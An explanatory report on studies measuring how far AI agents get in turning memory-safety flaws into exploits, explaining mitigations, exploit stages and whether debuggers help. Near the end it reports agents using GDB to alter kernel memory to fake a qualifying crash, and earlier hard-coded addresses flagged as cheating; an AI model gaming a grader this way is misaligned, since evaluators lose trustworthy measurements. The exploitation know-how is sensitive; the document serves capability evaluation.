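# Do Debuggers and Runtime Traces Help AI Agents Build Multi-Step Exploits?

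## What does building an exploit involve, and what can a debugger show?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to make the program do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is an input, or a small program, that uses the flaw to cause an actual breach, such as running unauthorised code or reading a protected file. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes a good deal of work. For example, a flaw in an image decoder may only crash it when a user opens a damaged picture. Several further steps, each dependent on earlier ones, have to succeed before the same flaw lets an outsider run commands on the machine. This sequence is called an exploit chain. Security researchers build chains to judge how serious a flaw is and which repairs are urgent, and attackers build them to break in.

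AI agents can now do some of this work. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents real vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the strongest agents turned a fair number of them into working exploits. Many of the steps depend on facts that exist only while the program runs, such as where an object sits in memory or what a variable holds when the program crashes. Human specialists get these facts from a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows its memory, variables and registers (the small storage slots inside the processor). Researchers have begun to test whether agents also need this information and how much it helps them.

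### Memory errors and the protections against them

Most of the experiments concern memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are typical of programs written in C and C++. These programs handle memory through pointers, variables that hold the address of an object, and neither language checks that a pointer still points to the intended object. According to the survey *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), every such exploit begins when a pointer becomes invalid and the program then uses it. Later work still builds on the survey's step-by-step model of memory attacks.

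A spatial error occurs when a pointer goes outside the bounds of its object. For example, a program that reserves room for 64 characters and copies in 80 writes 16 characters over adjacent memory. A temporal error, or use-after-free, occurs when the program releases an object and later follows an old pointer to it. This is dangerous once the program has given the same memory to a new object, because it then reads the new object's contents as though they belonged to the old one, and an attacker may have supplied those contents. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, add two other pointer errors, in which the program mistakes an object of one type for another or reads memory that it has never properly filled in.

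Where an object is stored determines what a memory error can reach. The stack holds a block of memory for each function in progress, containing the function's local variables and its return address, the place in the code where execution resumes when the function ends. An overflow on the stack can overwrite that return address. The heap holds objects that the program requests and releases in any order while it runs. A library routine called the allocator hands out this memory and records which pieces are free, often storing those records right beside the objects. An overflow on the heap therefore overwrites whatever the program's earlier requests and releases have left next to the object, which can rarely be determined from the source code alone.

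*Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) points out that attacks of this kind could not start if every memory access were valid. But Szekeres and colleagues considered it unrealistic to rewrite the billions of lines of C and C++ already in use. Defenders have instead added mitigations, each of which denies the attacker something specific. These make exploitation harder but leave the vulnerability in place.

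A stack canary guards against undetected overwrites of the return address. The compiler places a secret value in front of the address and has the function check that value before returning. An overflow that reaches the return address will normally have altered the canary on the way, so the program stops itself. Non-executable memory prevents attackers from running code they have sent in as data. Attackers responded by steering programs into code that was already there, which requires knowing where that code is. Address randomisation (ASLR) hides these locations by loading code and data at different addresses on each run. It covers the main program only if the developers compiled that program to work at any address.

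A sandbox limits what an attacker can reach. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, has a sandbox around its own heap. This sandbox replaces full pointers with bounded entries in a table. Wang and colleagues explain that a corrupted object inside it therefore does not directly give the attacker an arbitrary address outside it. Other sandboxes work from outside the program and restrict which files or system functions it may use. These do not stop an attacker from taking over the program, but they limit the damage afterwards.

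### Five stages from flaw to breach

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* (Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, 2026) divides the process from flaw to breach into five stages. In the first, discovery, the attacker learns which piece of code mishandles memory and under what condition. In the second, the attacker produces a triggering input, which is a file, message or script that reaches the faulty code and makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing. Many papers call this input a proof of concept, or PoC. It must pass every check the program makes on the way to the flaw, so the attacker needs the flaw's location from the first stage and an accurate picture of the path to it.

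A crash proves that the flaw is real, but little else. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents attack compiled programs without seeing the source code. It lists the questions that a memory error leaves open: which address the attacker can affect, what value can go there, how far the damage extends, when it happens, and which later operation will use the damaged memory.

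With address randomisation on, the attacker also doesn't know which address to target. The third stage, the address leak, provides one. The attacker uses the memory error to make the running program disclose a pointer in data it sends back. The input that triggers the error must not crash the program, because a program that restarts after a crash normally loads at new addresses, which makes the leaked pointer useless.

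Once the attacker has an address and a memory error they can trigger on demand, the fourth stage is to build a primitive, a reusable ability such as reading memory at any chosen address or writing a chosen value there. The fifth stage is to take control of the program. The attacker overwrites a value that the processor will later use as the address of its next instruction, such as a return address or a stored function pointer. When the program uses that value, execution jumps to the address the attacker chose. The attacker needs a working write, the location of the value to overwrite, and the address of some useful code to put in its place. Some attacks succeed without this kind of control. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of changing a variable that records whether the current user is an administrator, which is enough even though the program still runs only its own code.

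In practice the order is looser. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades attacks on V8 by 16 separate capabilities, and several primitives come before the address leak. The attacker first learns to read and write within the engine's sandbox, then locates the program, its standard library and the stack, each of which counts as a separate leak. Jacobs and colleagues model exploitation as a graph with loops, since real exploits often trigger several memory errors and the attacker gains a little more knowledge or power from each. The five stages are therefore better read as a list of dependencies than as a fixed sequence.

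### The agent and its harness

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a language model designed to solve a task and equipped with the tools to do it. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, instructions and limits. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the harness sends the model its input, carries out the tool calls in the reply and determines when the run ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, each built around its company's own models.

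A model working on an exploit therefore has no direct view of the target. It outputs a command, for example to read the memory at some address, and the harness runs the command and returns the result as text. If the harness doesn't support that command or cuts the result short, even a very capable model has to work without that information. For this reason, Anthropic describes any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the harness and model working together, and a low score may be due to either.

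### What each tool reveals

Source code describes what a program could do with any input, while runtime tools show what it did in one run with one input, including details determined by the compiler, the allocator and the operating system that do not appear in the source.

The basic tool is the debugger, and GDB is the standard one on Linux. According to the GDB manual's *Breakpoints* chapter, a breakpoint stops the program when execution reaches a chosen line, function or address, and the user can attach conditions to it. The user can then see how far apart two variables are in memory, or which bytes of the input ended up in a particular pointer. A watchpoint stops the program when a chosen value changes, so it is the natural way to find out which line changed that value.

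A memory map lists the start and end of each region of a program's memory and whether the program may read, write or execute its contents. GDB add-ons such as pwndbg show the heap in more detail, listing its free and occupied pieces in order along with the allocator's records. Fujiwara and colleagues regard this sort of hidden runtime state as the main obstacle for the agents they studied. In some of their heap challenges, triggering the flaw silently damaged the allocator's records, and later steps failed for reasons the agent could not diagnose. Inspecting the heap after each step might have exposed the damage, but the agent would also have had to know that this was worth doing.

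Record-and-replay tools address another problem, which is that two runs of a program are rarely identical. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) presents rr, which records a single execution and can replay it any number of times. According to *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019), rr saves the results of operating-system requests that could vary between runs, and the order in which the program's threads (its parallel strands of execution) ran. It reuses both during replay. A debugger on top of rr can also run the program backwards. Someone who finds a corrupted pointer at the crash can set a watchpoint on it and go back to the moment it changed.

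A system-call trace records the requests that a program makes to the operating system. On Linux, the usual tool for this is strace. Each entry gives the request, its arguments and its result, such as a file opened, a block of memory obtained or a permission refused. The trace is useful for checking whether an input had any effect outside the program and where a run broke off. It does not record what the program did to its own memory between requests, which is where most of an exploit takes place.

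Sanitizers are checks that the compiler builds into a special version of the program. The best known, AddressSanitizer, reports the first invalid memory access, including the kind of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. This is close to ideal for finding a triggering input, because it reports errors that would pass unnoticed in the ordinary program. It is of little use for the later stages, because the program halts where exploitation would begin. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild their ordinary application targets without sanitizers for that reason.

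A sanitizer report can be insufficient even for diagnosing a bug. *Debugharness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that repairs vulnerabilities automatically, gives an example from mruby, an interpreter for Ruby. When a Ruby program deleted a method, the interpreter failed to clear a saved reference to it from a cache. The interpreter crashed later, when it fetched the stale reference and tried to call it. The function at fault had already returned, so it did not appear in the reported chain of calls, and it was in a different file from the crash. Agents that had only the report and the source code got stuck at the crash site. An agent with a debugger could pause the program just before the bad call, see that the reference was stale, and use watchpoints to trace it back to the deletion. These agents were trying to repair the bug, but an attacker has to trace the same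 history to find out what a crash can be used for.

### Why a debugger cannot supply the target's addresses

Suppose a program contains two routines, A and B. The attacker can make the program disclose A's address and wants to redirect execution to B. The compiler has fixed A at 1,500 bytes from the start of the program and B at 4,700 bytes. The address of the start, called the base, changes on every run. The attacker runs a copy of the program twice under a debugger, with randomisation on. The addresses here are invented and far shorter than real ones.

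| | Base | Address of A | Address of B | Distance from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First local run | 4,000,000 | 4,001,500 | 4,004,700 | 3,200 |
| Second local run | 9,200,000 | 9,201,500 | 9,204,700 | 3,200 |
| Live target | unknown | unknown | unknown | 3,200 |

Every address is the base plus a fixed offset, so the base cancels out of the difference: (base + 4,700) − (base + 1,500) = 3,200. The distance found with the debugger therefore also holds for the live target, provided that the target runs the same build of the program. Nothing else in the table carries over, so an exploit that relied on the address 4,004,700 from the first local run would already fail in the second. But if the live target leaks that A is at 6,801,500, the attacker can add 3,200 to get B's address, 6,804,700.

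More local runs would not reveal the target's base address, because each run draws its own random base. The ExploitGym benchmark likewise gives the agent the program files to study and a separate remote target to attack, and Fujiwara and colleagues also made their agents attack a service over a network. The distance between two addresses stays fixed only within one region of memory, because the operating system places the program, its libraries, the heap and the stack separately. An address from the stack therefore does not by itself locate the program's code, so Lee and Brumley test for the three leaks one by one.

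Some attacks need no address leak. A flaw may let the attacker overwrite a neighbouring object at a known distance without learning either object's address, and some programs run without full randomisation. If a service tolerates many failed attempts, the attacker may also be able to guess the address. But when an exploit needs an exact address in a randomised program on someone else's machine, inspecting a local copy cannot replace the leak. It can make the leak easier to design, because it shows which pointers the flaw can reach and what each one points to.

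### When the tools alter the result

Debugging can change the behaviour it is meant to observe. On Linux, GDB by default turns off address randomisation for the programs it starts, so addresses stay the same between sessions. With that setting, both local runs in the table would have shown the same base, and an agent could easily have mistaken an address for a constant. The GDB manual also warns that a bug can disappear under the debugger if it occurs only when the program loads at certain addresses.

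Debugging tools can also change a program's timing. Without hardware support for a watchpoint, GDB runs the program one step at a time and tests the value after each step, which is hundreds of times slower than normal execution according to the GDB manual's *Set Watchpoints* chapter. The rr recorder runs threads one at a time instead of in parallel. A flaw that depends on precise timing between two threads may behave quite differently under either tool. Sanitizers change the memory layout by leaving guard space around objects, so distances measured in a sanitizer build may not hold in the ordinary build.

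It is also hard to measure what a debugger contributes through an ablation, in which researchers remove it and see what changes. Many agents work through a command shell, and a shell on a machine with GDB installed already gives access to a debugger. The ExploitBench environment includes GDB and pwndbg among its standard utilities. Wijayadi and colleagues provide GDB, strace and Valgrind, which checks the memory accesses of compiled programs. In their review of existing agents, Radey and colleagues found both dedicated debugger commands and general shell access. EnIGMA+ has four debugger commands, one of which passes any instruction to GDB, while HackSynth lets the model run any shell command.

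If researchers remove the dedicated debugger commands but leave the shell, the agent can still run a debugger from the shell. Even if they uninstall GDB, an agent with access to software repositories may be able to reinstall a tool, and one CyberBinGym run included an unplanned installation of Valgrind. Agents in ExploitBench may also rebuild V8 with any instrumentation they like, so they could add statements that print the contents of memory without using a debugger. An agent "without tools" in one experiment may therefore see far more of the running program than an agent "without tools" in another, which cannot run the target at all. The label "with tools" can also mislead, because a debugger can be installed for a whole run without the agent ever starting it.

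## At which stage do agents stop?

Most security benchmarks record only success or failure, so an agent that never finds the flaw gets the same score as one that fails at the final step. Two research groups published more detailed measurements in 2026. Their results help distinguish agents that lack a fact about the running program, which a debugger might supply, from agents that have the facts and still go wrong.

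### Competition challenges and the address leak

Fujiwara and colleagues at Ricerca Security tested two agents, Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.3, on 28 challenges from capture-the-flag contests. In these challenges, players attack a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a secret string to prove they succeeded. The challenges came from 11 contests held between September 2025 and March 2026, after both models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. Each agent had up to three 60-minute attempts per challenge. Two specialists with at least five years' experience of exploitation then read the logs of the failed runs and independently marked the last stage the agent had completed.

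The table gives the count for Claude Opus 4.6 first and GPT-5.3 second. A challenge counts towards a stage if at least one attempt reached that stage.

| Target | Challenges | Found the flaw | Triggered it | Leaked an address | Built a primitive | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, without heap challenges | 10 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Heap challenges | 7 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
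| Operating-system kernel | 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| JavaScript engine | 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Escape from a virtual machine | 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| All | 28 | 27 / 26 | 26 / 26 | 15 / 18 | 12 / 19 | 11 / 16 |

Both agents found the flaw almost every time and nearly always produced an input that triggered it. The largest drop came at the address leak, where Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 26 challenges to 15 and GPT-5.3 from 26 to 18. Once they had leaked an address, the agents usually solved the challenge, with Claude Opus 4.6 solving 11 of 15 and GPT-5.3 solving 16 of 18.

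The agents had almost no trouble getting a leak in the ten ordinary programs, but leaks were harder to get in the seven heap challenges. There, Claude Opus 4.6 triggered six flaws but got only one leak, and GPT-5.3 got three. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the researchers' view that hidden runtime state matters more than the type of vulnerability.

### Skipped steps and unnoticed damage

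Most failures in the logs were of two kinds. In one, the agent tried to go straight from the flaw to control of the program. For example, in a challenge built on QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, GPT-5.3 exploited a use-after-free to overwrite a function pointer, which let it choose where execution would go next. But the program loaded at random addresses and the agent had not leaked one, so it had no valid address to put in the pointer, and the program crashed. The agent had to redesign the exploit from scratch and ran out of time.

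A debugger on a local copy would not have supplied the missing address. The agent made a planning mistake. To prevent such mistakes, Fujiwara and colleagues suggest dividing the work into explicit sub-goals and requiring the agent to complete each one before starting the next.

The other common failure, unnoticed damage to the allocator's records, seems much more like one a debugger could help with. In one heap challenge, a separate thread wrote encrypted data over memory the program had already freed, which destroyed the allocator's list of free memory. Claude Opus 4.6 triggered the flaw correctly, but everything it then tried on the heap failed because the allocator was already broken. The agent did not recognise the cause and kept repeating the same approach.

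Fujiwara and colleagues therefore recommend that agents inspect the allocator's state at each stage, and they call debugger integration "a promising direction", but they did not test it. Their paper also does not list the software in the agents' container, so the agents may have had a debugger and not used it at the right moment. The logs show that Claude Code invented paths to scripts for Ghidra, a program for analysing compiled code, and that Codex tried to run utilities that were not installed. Neither error depended on how many tools the prompt mentioned.

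### More time and a second attempt

Fujiwara and colleagues also tried two changes that added no tools. They first doubled the time limit to 120 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 16 challenges instead of 11, and GPT-5.3 solved 23 instead of 16. Both agents still failed the hardest heap and kernel challenges.

Address randomisation often only delayed GPT-5.3, because a second hour removed seven of its twelve failures. The figures for this model therefore support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that address randomisation remains an effective barrier even when agents have more time.

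For the other change, the researchers gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges. The success rate per attempt, across both agents, rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five challenges for the first time. Some improvement was likely anyway because the researchers had chosen challenges on which the agents had done badly, though probably not this much. Fujiwara and colleagues attribute the gain to corrected strategy. The logs may also have saved time, since they can contain crashes and memory contents that the agent spent most of its first hour collecting. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

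### Sixteen capabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine

Competition programs are small, but ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, May 2026) tests agents on V8, which has millions of lines of code, with all its usual mitigations switched on. The benchmark consists of 41 vulnerabilities that Google has already patched. For each one, the agent receives the source code, a short description and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. The agent can find the flaw mostly by reading the patch, so the interesting results concern the later stages of building an exploit.

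Each run lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning by the model plus one tool call. Lee and Brumley limited turns because limits on time or money would penalise models whose providers are slow or expensive. Each model made three runs per vulnerability, and a capability counts if the agent showed it in any of them.

An automatic grader checks the 16 capabilities, with no human or language model as judge. It tests whether an input triggers the flaw by running the input on both the vulnerable and the repaired version of V8 and comparing the results. It tests a primitive by setting a fresh challenge, such as placing a random number in memory and checking whether the exploit can read it back. It repeats this in three rounds with different memory layouts and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds in all three. An exploit that works only some of the time therefore gets less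 credit than it might deserve.

The 16 capabilities form five tiers, with the first at the top. The table shows the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in the main setting. This setting adds no coaching and uses the same simple harness for every model. All the models were publicly available except Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic research model.

| Tier | What the agent has to show | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
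|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | An input that reaches the patched code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | An input that triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | A primitive inside the engine's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | An address leak, or memory access outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Control over where execution goes | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Running code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

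Lee and Brumley tested four more public models. GLM 5.1 built a primitive inside the sandbox on three vulnerabilities, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 built none. Of the eight public models, four rarely got beyond triggering the flaw. The other four built primitives inside the sandbox, but only GPT-5.5 got out of it, on two vulnerabilities.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own account of these results, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the escape from the sandbox a "capability cliff". Mythos Preview also seems to have struggled with this step, although Lee and Brumley write that it met no boundary within the ladder. It reached the second tier on 14 fewer vulnerabilities than the third, its largest drop between tiers, and the first tier on only three fewer than the second. This resembles the result from the competition challenges, since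 the second tier requires the agent to learn real addresses and reach memory outside the engine's own area, and an agent that managed this could usually reach the first tier too.

Successful runs also spent most of their effort getting from read and write access inside the sandbox to code execution. On the vulnerabilities where Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically built its first primitives within about 40 turns and could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60. It achieved code execution between turns 110 and 200.

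Small differences in these counts mean little. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 vulnerabilities in the main setting and on 16 in a second setting with coaching. Cheng and colleagues report a combined total of 21, which implies that it succeeded in both settings on only 13 vulnerabilities and in just one setting on the other eight. It is also unclear who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues state that Anthropic ran the Claude models and that Lee and Brumley verified the results, whereas Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits and had no involvement in the measurements.

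### The same debugger for every model

Every model in ExploitBench had the same command shell, V8 builds and debugging tools, and was told it could use pwndbg on a local copy. Debugger access therefore cannot explain why one model reached code execution on 18 vulnerabilities while eight other models reached it on none.

The debugger may still matter. Every model had it, so these results don't show whether Mythos Preview would have managed 18, or five, by reading code alone. The stronger model may also have got more out of the same tool. The harness cut the output of every command to 2,000 characters and stopped any command after 60 seconds. Under those limits an agent cannot print a large stretch of memory and browse it, so it has to know roughly what it is looking for and request something specific. Models may well differ in their ability to do that.

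How far the agents got also depended on the type of vulnerability. The public models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. In these flaws, the engine treats one type of object as another, and turning that error into a primitive takes few steps. The same models built no primitives from flaws in the just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used JavaScript into machine code while a page runs.

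A compiler flaw of this kind makes V8 produce subtly wrong machine code. The program often doesn't crash, and a sanitizer reports nothing because no invalid memory access occurs at that point. A debugger can show the faulty instructions, but an agent will recognise them as faulty only if it has already worked out what the compiler should have produced. Lee and Brumley suggest that most of the models couldn't reason across the compiler's optimisation passes, whose order determines whether the flaw appears. Mythos Preview evidently could in some cases, since three of its 18 successes came from this group.

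### What the harness changes

Lee and Brumley also measured the harness's effect while keeping the target and its tools the same. In the coaching setting, the harness sends the model extra messages when it has gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, when it has used three quarters of its turns, and when it tries to stop early. GPT-5.5 also ran in a third setting, under OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

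| GPT-5.5 | Primitive inside the sandbox | Memory or addresses outside it | Code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| With coaching | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Under Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

Each change let GPT-5.5 build primitives inside the sandbox on at least 50% more vulnerabilities, but neither helped it escape the sandbox more often. The single case of code execution came on a WebAssembly flaw where the model had already shown every other capability in the main setting, so Codex contributed only the last step of the exploit chain.

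Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with coaching. It reached the patched code on 29 vulnerabilities, down from 40, triggered 11, down from 23, and built a primitive on 8, down from 16. Some of this decline was probably due to a technical problem, because failed requests to the model's provider became about three times as common and ended runs early. With coaching, Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 27 vulnerabilities, up from 21, but reached code execution on two fewer.

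These differences are useful for judging the results of debugger experiments. A few reminder messages changed one model's result by nine vulnerabilities and another's by eight in the opposite direction. A researcher who gives an agent a debugger and also changes the instructions or the turn limit could easily mistake the effect of those other changes for an effect of the debugger.

### Addresses that worked only once

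Lee and Brumley searched the records of 615 runs from the main setting for signs of cheating. They most often found a fixed memory address written into the exploit, which appeared in 429 submissions. None of these submissions earned credit, because the addresses changed between the grader's three rounds. The instructions to every agent included a warning that fixed addresses would not pass.

An agent can produce such a submission from a correct observation. It leaks an address or reads one in the debugger, then copies it into the exploit as if it were the same on every run. More debugger output would not correct this mistake, because the agent read the address correctly but misjudged how long it would stay valid. Running the exploit several times with randomisation on would expose the error, which is in effect what the grader does.

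Lee and Brumley describe the addresses in the 429 submissions as "leaked or guessed", and their standard example, 0x12345678, is plainly a placeholder. The count therefore combines submissions that misused a leaked address with submissions that used a guessed one. It is also not a rate of failed attacks, because agents could submit as often as they liked, and a fixed address may be a sensible stand-in while an agent tests another part of its exploit.

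### Stopping with turns to spare

Lee and Brumley did not think the public models stalled for lack of turns, because many runs ended with a good part of the 300 turns unused. They attributed the stalls to the models' reasoning, but an agent that stops early may simply have given up.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested this on ExploitBench in November 2026 using two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with up to 2,000 turns per run. In the ordinary harness, a run ends when the model replies without calling a tool, for example with a message that further progress is impossible. More than 90% of runs ended this way. When the harness instead prompted the model to continue, and summarised the history whenever it grew too long, the average number of capabilities achieved, out of 16, rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39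 for MiMo.

Many of the summaries included a claim that some capability was impossible, and these claims were sometimes wrong. DeepSeek later achieved the supposedly impossible capability in 10.6% of the cases that Kang and colleagues compared, and MiMo did so in 13.7%. Runs without such a claim succeeded about twice as often as runs with one. This does not prove that the claims held the agents back, because harder tasks would lead to both more such claims and more failures.

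Kang and colleagues then built a method that restarts the agent from a fresh summary once it has tried to stop in four of its last 20 replies, and has it record any claim that something is impossible as unproven. They tested the method on the 21 vulnerabilities where Mythos Preview had reached code execution. Under the ordinary harness, neither DeepSeek nor MiMo reached code execution on any of them. With the new method, DeepSeek did so on two and MiMo on five. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the restarts. When the researchers removed the restarts but still had the agent record such claims as unproven, DeepSeek averaged 5.32 capabilities, fewer than its 5.95 with plain summaries.

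The agents had the same environment throughout, so these gains did not come from a new way to observe the running program. With plain summaries, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Even with the better method, MiMo failed to reach code execution on 16 of the 21 vulnerabilities. In some of the stalls that Lee and Brumley recorded, the agents probably gave up too early, but persistence alone does not get these models through most of the chains.

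### Scores since May 2026

Newer models get much further. Their developers mostly report the percentage of the 16 capabilities that a model shows on each vulnerability, averaged over all 41. Achieving code execution counts as showing all 16. In June 2026, the website CodingFleet listed 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 70% for Claude Opus 5, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI tested without its production safeguards.

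Under this scoring, a model can reach 100% only by achieving code execution on all 41 vulnerabilities. The best model in May achieved it on 18, although it had three attempts at each vulnerability and Astra had five. The benchmark supplied standard debugging tools both times, so a better debugger is unlikely to explain the rise.

Some of the improvement may come from models recalling known vulnerabilities or techniques. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra received the description and patch for one V8 vulnerability and failed to exploit it. The model then recalled a different known vulnerability and used it to achieve code execution. Lee and Brumley had argued that their changing memory layouts prevent an agent from benefiting from a memorised exploit. The layouts defeat memorised addresses, but they don't stop an agent from adapting a remembered vulnerability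 or technique to each run.

Because of such concerns, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, too recently to be in Astra's training data (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The fall from 100% does not measure memorisation alone, because the new test requires code execution, which some of the vulnerabilities may not allow. Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test and used them in its exploit chains.

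According to OpenAI, the 300-turn cap also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score in this comparison, and with fewer limits the model scored 11.5%, about twice its earlier score.

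## What happens when the debugger is taken away?

Every agent in ExploitBench had a debugger, so measuring how much it helps requires testing agents without one. Two groups did this in early 2026. Removing the debugger made almost no difference in one experiment, but in the other the agent lost about one in seven of its successes.

### The expectation from Project Naptime

Work from 2024 gave good reason to expect a large effect. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, argued that a language model looking for vulnerabilities should have the tools of a human researcher, including a debugger. They built a harness on this principle, Project Naptime, and tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs that Meta had written to test models' security skills. In one group of tests, the model had to exploit a buffer overflow to make the program print a score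 it could not normally reach. GPT-4 Turbo's result on these tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 with Naptime.

The debugger was only one of many changes. Meta had shown the model a source file and required an answer with no reasoning. Naptime let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts, inspect the program in a debugger and have its answer checked automatically, over up to 16 steps. The model also had ten attempts at each test when it got the perfect score. With a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71. Even without the tools, the score with Meta's original prompt rose from 0.02 with one attempt to 0.20 with twenty.

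Some of the other changes also had large effects. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's twenty-attempt score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. In a harder group of tests, where the model had to crash the program, compiling the targets with AddressSanitizer doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. Adding the whole Naptime toolset raised it only to 0.36. Glazunov and Brand never ran Naptime without its debugger, so their results can't show how much of the twentyfold gain came from the debugger.

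### One hundred kernel vulnerabilities

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the debugger from their agent, K-REPRO. The agent receives a patch for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and has to write a program that triggers the flaw the patch repairs. These flaws are N-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known but remain on machines that have not been updated. The researchers took 100 of them from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for working kernel exploits, so each flaw was known to be exploitable.

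The agent's target is a kernel built from the code just before the patch and run in a virtual machine. The agent can browse the kernel's source, compile and upload test programs, run commands in the virtual machine and control GDB. The kernel includes KASAN, the kernel counterpart to AddressSanitizer, which reports invalid memory accesses. A run succeeds when the agent's program crashes the kernel. Pu and colleagues tested two models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its "XHigh" reasoning level and GPT-5.1 Codex at "Medium", and changed one thing at a time. The table gives successes out of 100.

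| Condition | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56 | 47 |
| Full system, run again | 52 | not run |
| No GDB | 55 | 47 |
| Shorter instructions | 50 | 46 |
| No specialised command-line utilities | 46 | 50 |
| No commit messages | 39 | 36 |

Without GDB, XHigh had one fewer success and Medium had the same number. The removal seems to have been thorough. Pu and colleagues took away the GDB tools, deleted every mention of them from the instructions and told the agent not to install another debugger, and the logs show that it obeyed. Some agents tried the kernel's built-in tracing features instead, but these were switched off in the researchers' kernels.

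Commit messages, the notes in which developers explain their patches, mattered far more than the debugger. Removing them had no net effect on XHigh for the 13 patches whose message did not mention a triggerable bug. For the 79 whose message mentioned the bug without explaining how to trigger it, XHigh's success rate fell by 19 percentage points.

When the researchers removed utilities that configure parts of the kernel, such as its packet filter, the agents read more source code and wrote programs that called the kernel directly. XHigh then succeeded in ten fewer cases and Medium in three more. There is no obvious reason why losing a tool would help, and a gain of three cases could easily be due to chance.

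### What the agents did with GDB

XHigh set breakpoints in 62 of the 100 cases and Medium in 60, and the kernel stopped at one or more of them in 59 and 54 cases, respectively. Across all the runs, the agents issued only three commands to step through code line by line. Instead, they stopped the kernel at a chosen place and read values, about five per case on average.

In all 29 failed XHigh runs with breakpoints, execution reached at least one breakpoint. These agents had typically reached code they considered relevant but still could not trigger the flaw. Pu and colleagues also read ten successful XHigh runs. The agents in those runs had mostly used GDB to confirm their belief that their program reached the right code or changed the right value, and the results rarely led them to correct anything important.

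Such checks are of little use to an agent that has misunderstood the flaw. In one case, the patch and its message both pointed to a particular type of kernel object, and the agent spent its effort trying to corrupt an object of that type. The public exploit corrupts a related type that the patch never mentions. The agent failed under every condition. Pu and colleagues examined 13 vulnerabilities that had a public explanation but that no agent had triggered, and they attributed eight of the failures to a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

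The results with shorter instructions give another reason to doubt that frequent debugging brings success. The full instructions urged the agent to form and test hypotheses. Without that advice, the number of successful XHigh runs that used breakpoints fell from 33 to 5, but total successes fell by only six. Breakpoints remained fairly common in failed runs, so the agents had apparently begun turning to GDB when stuck.

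In four cases, the agent used GDB to cheat. It altered the kernel's memory or called kernel functions from the debugger, causing a crash that no ordinary user could have caused. Pu and colleagues counted these as failures. A benchmark that checked only for a crash would have counted them as successes, inflating the debugger's results by more than its measured benefit in this study.

### How much 100 cases can show

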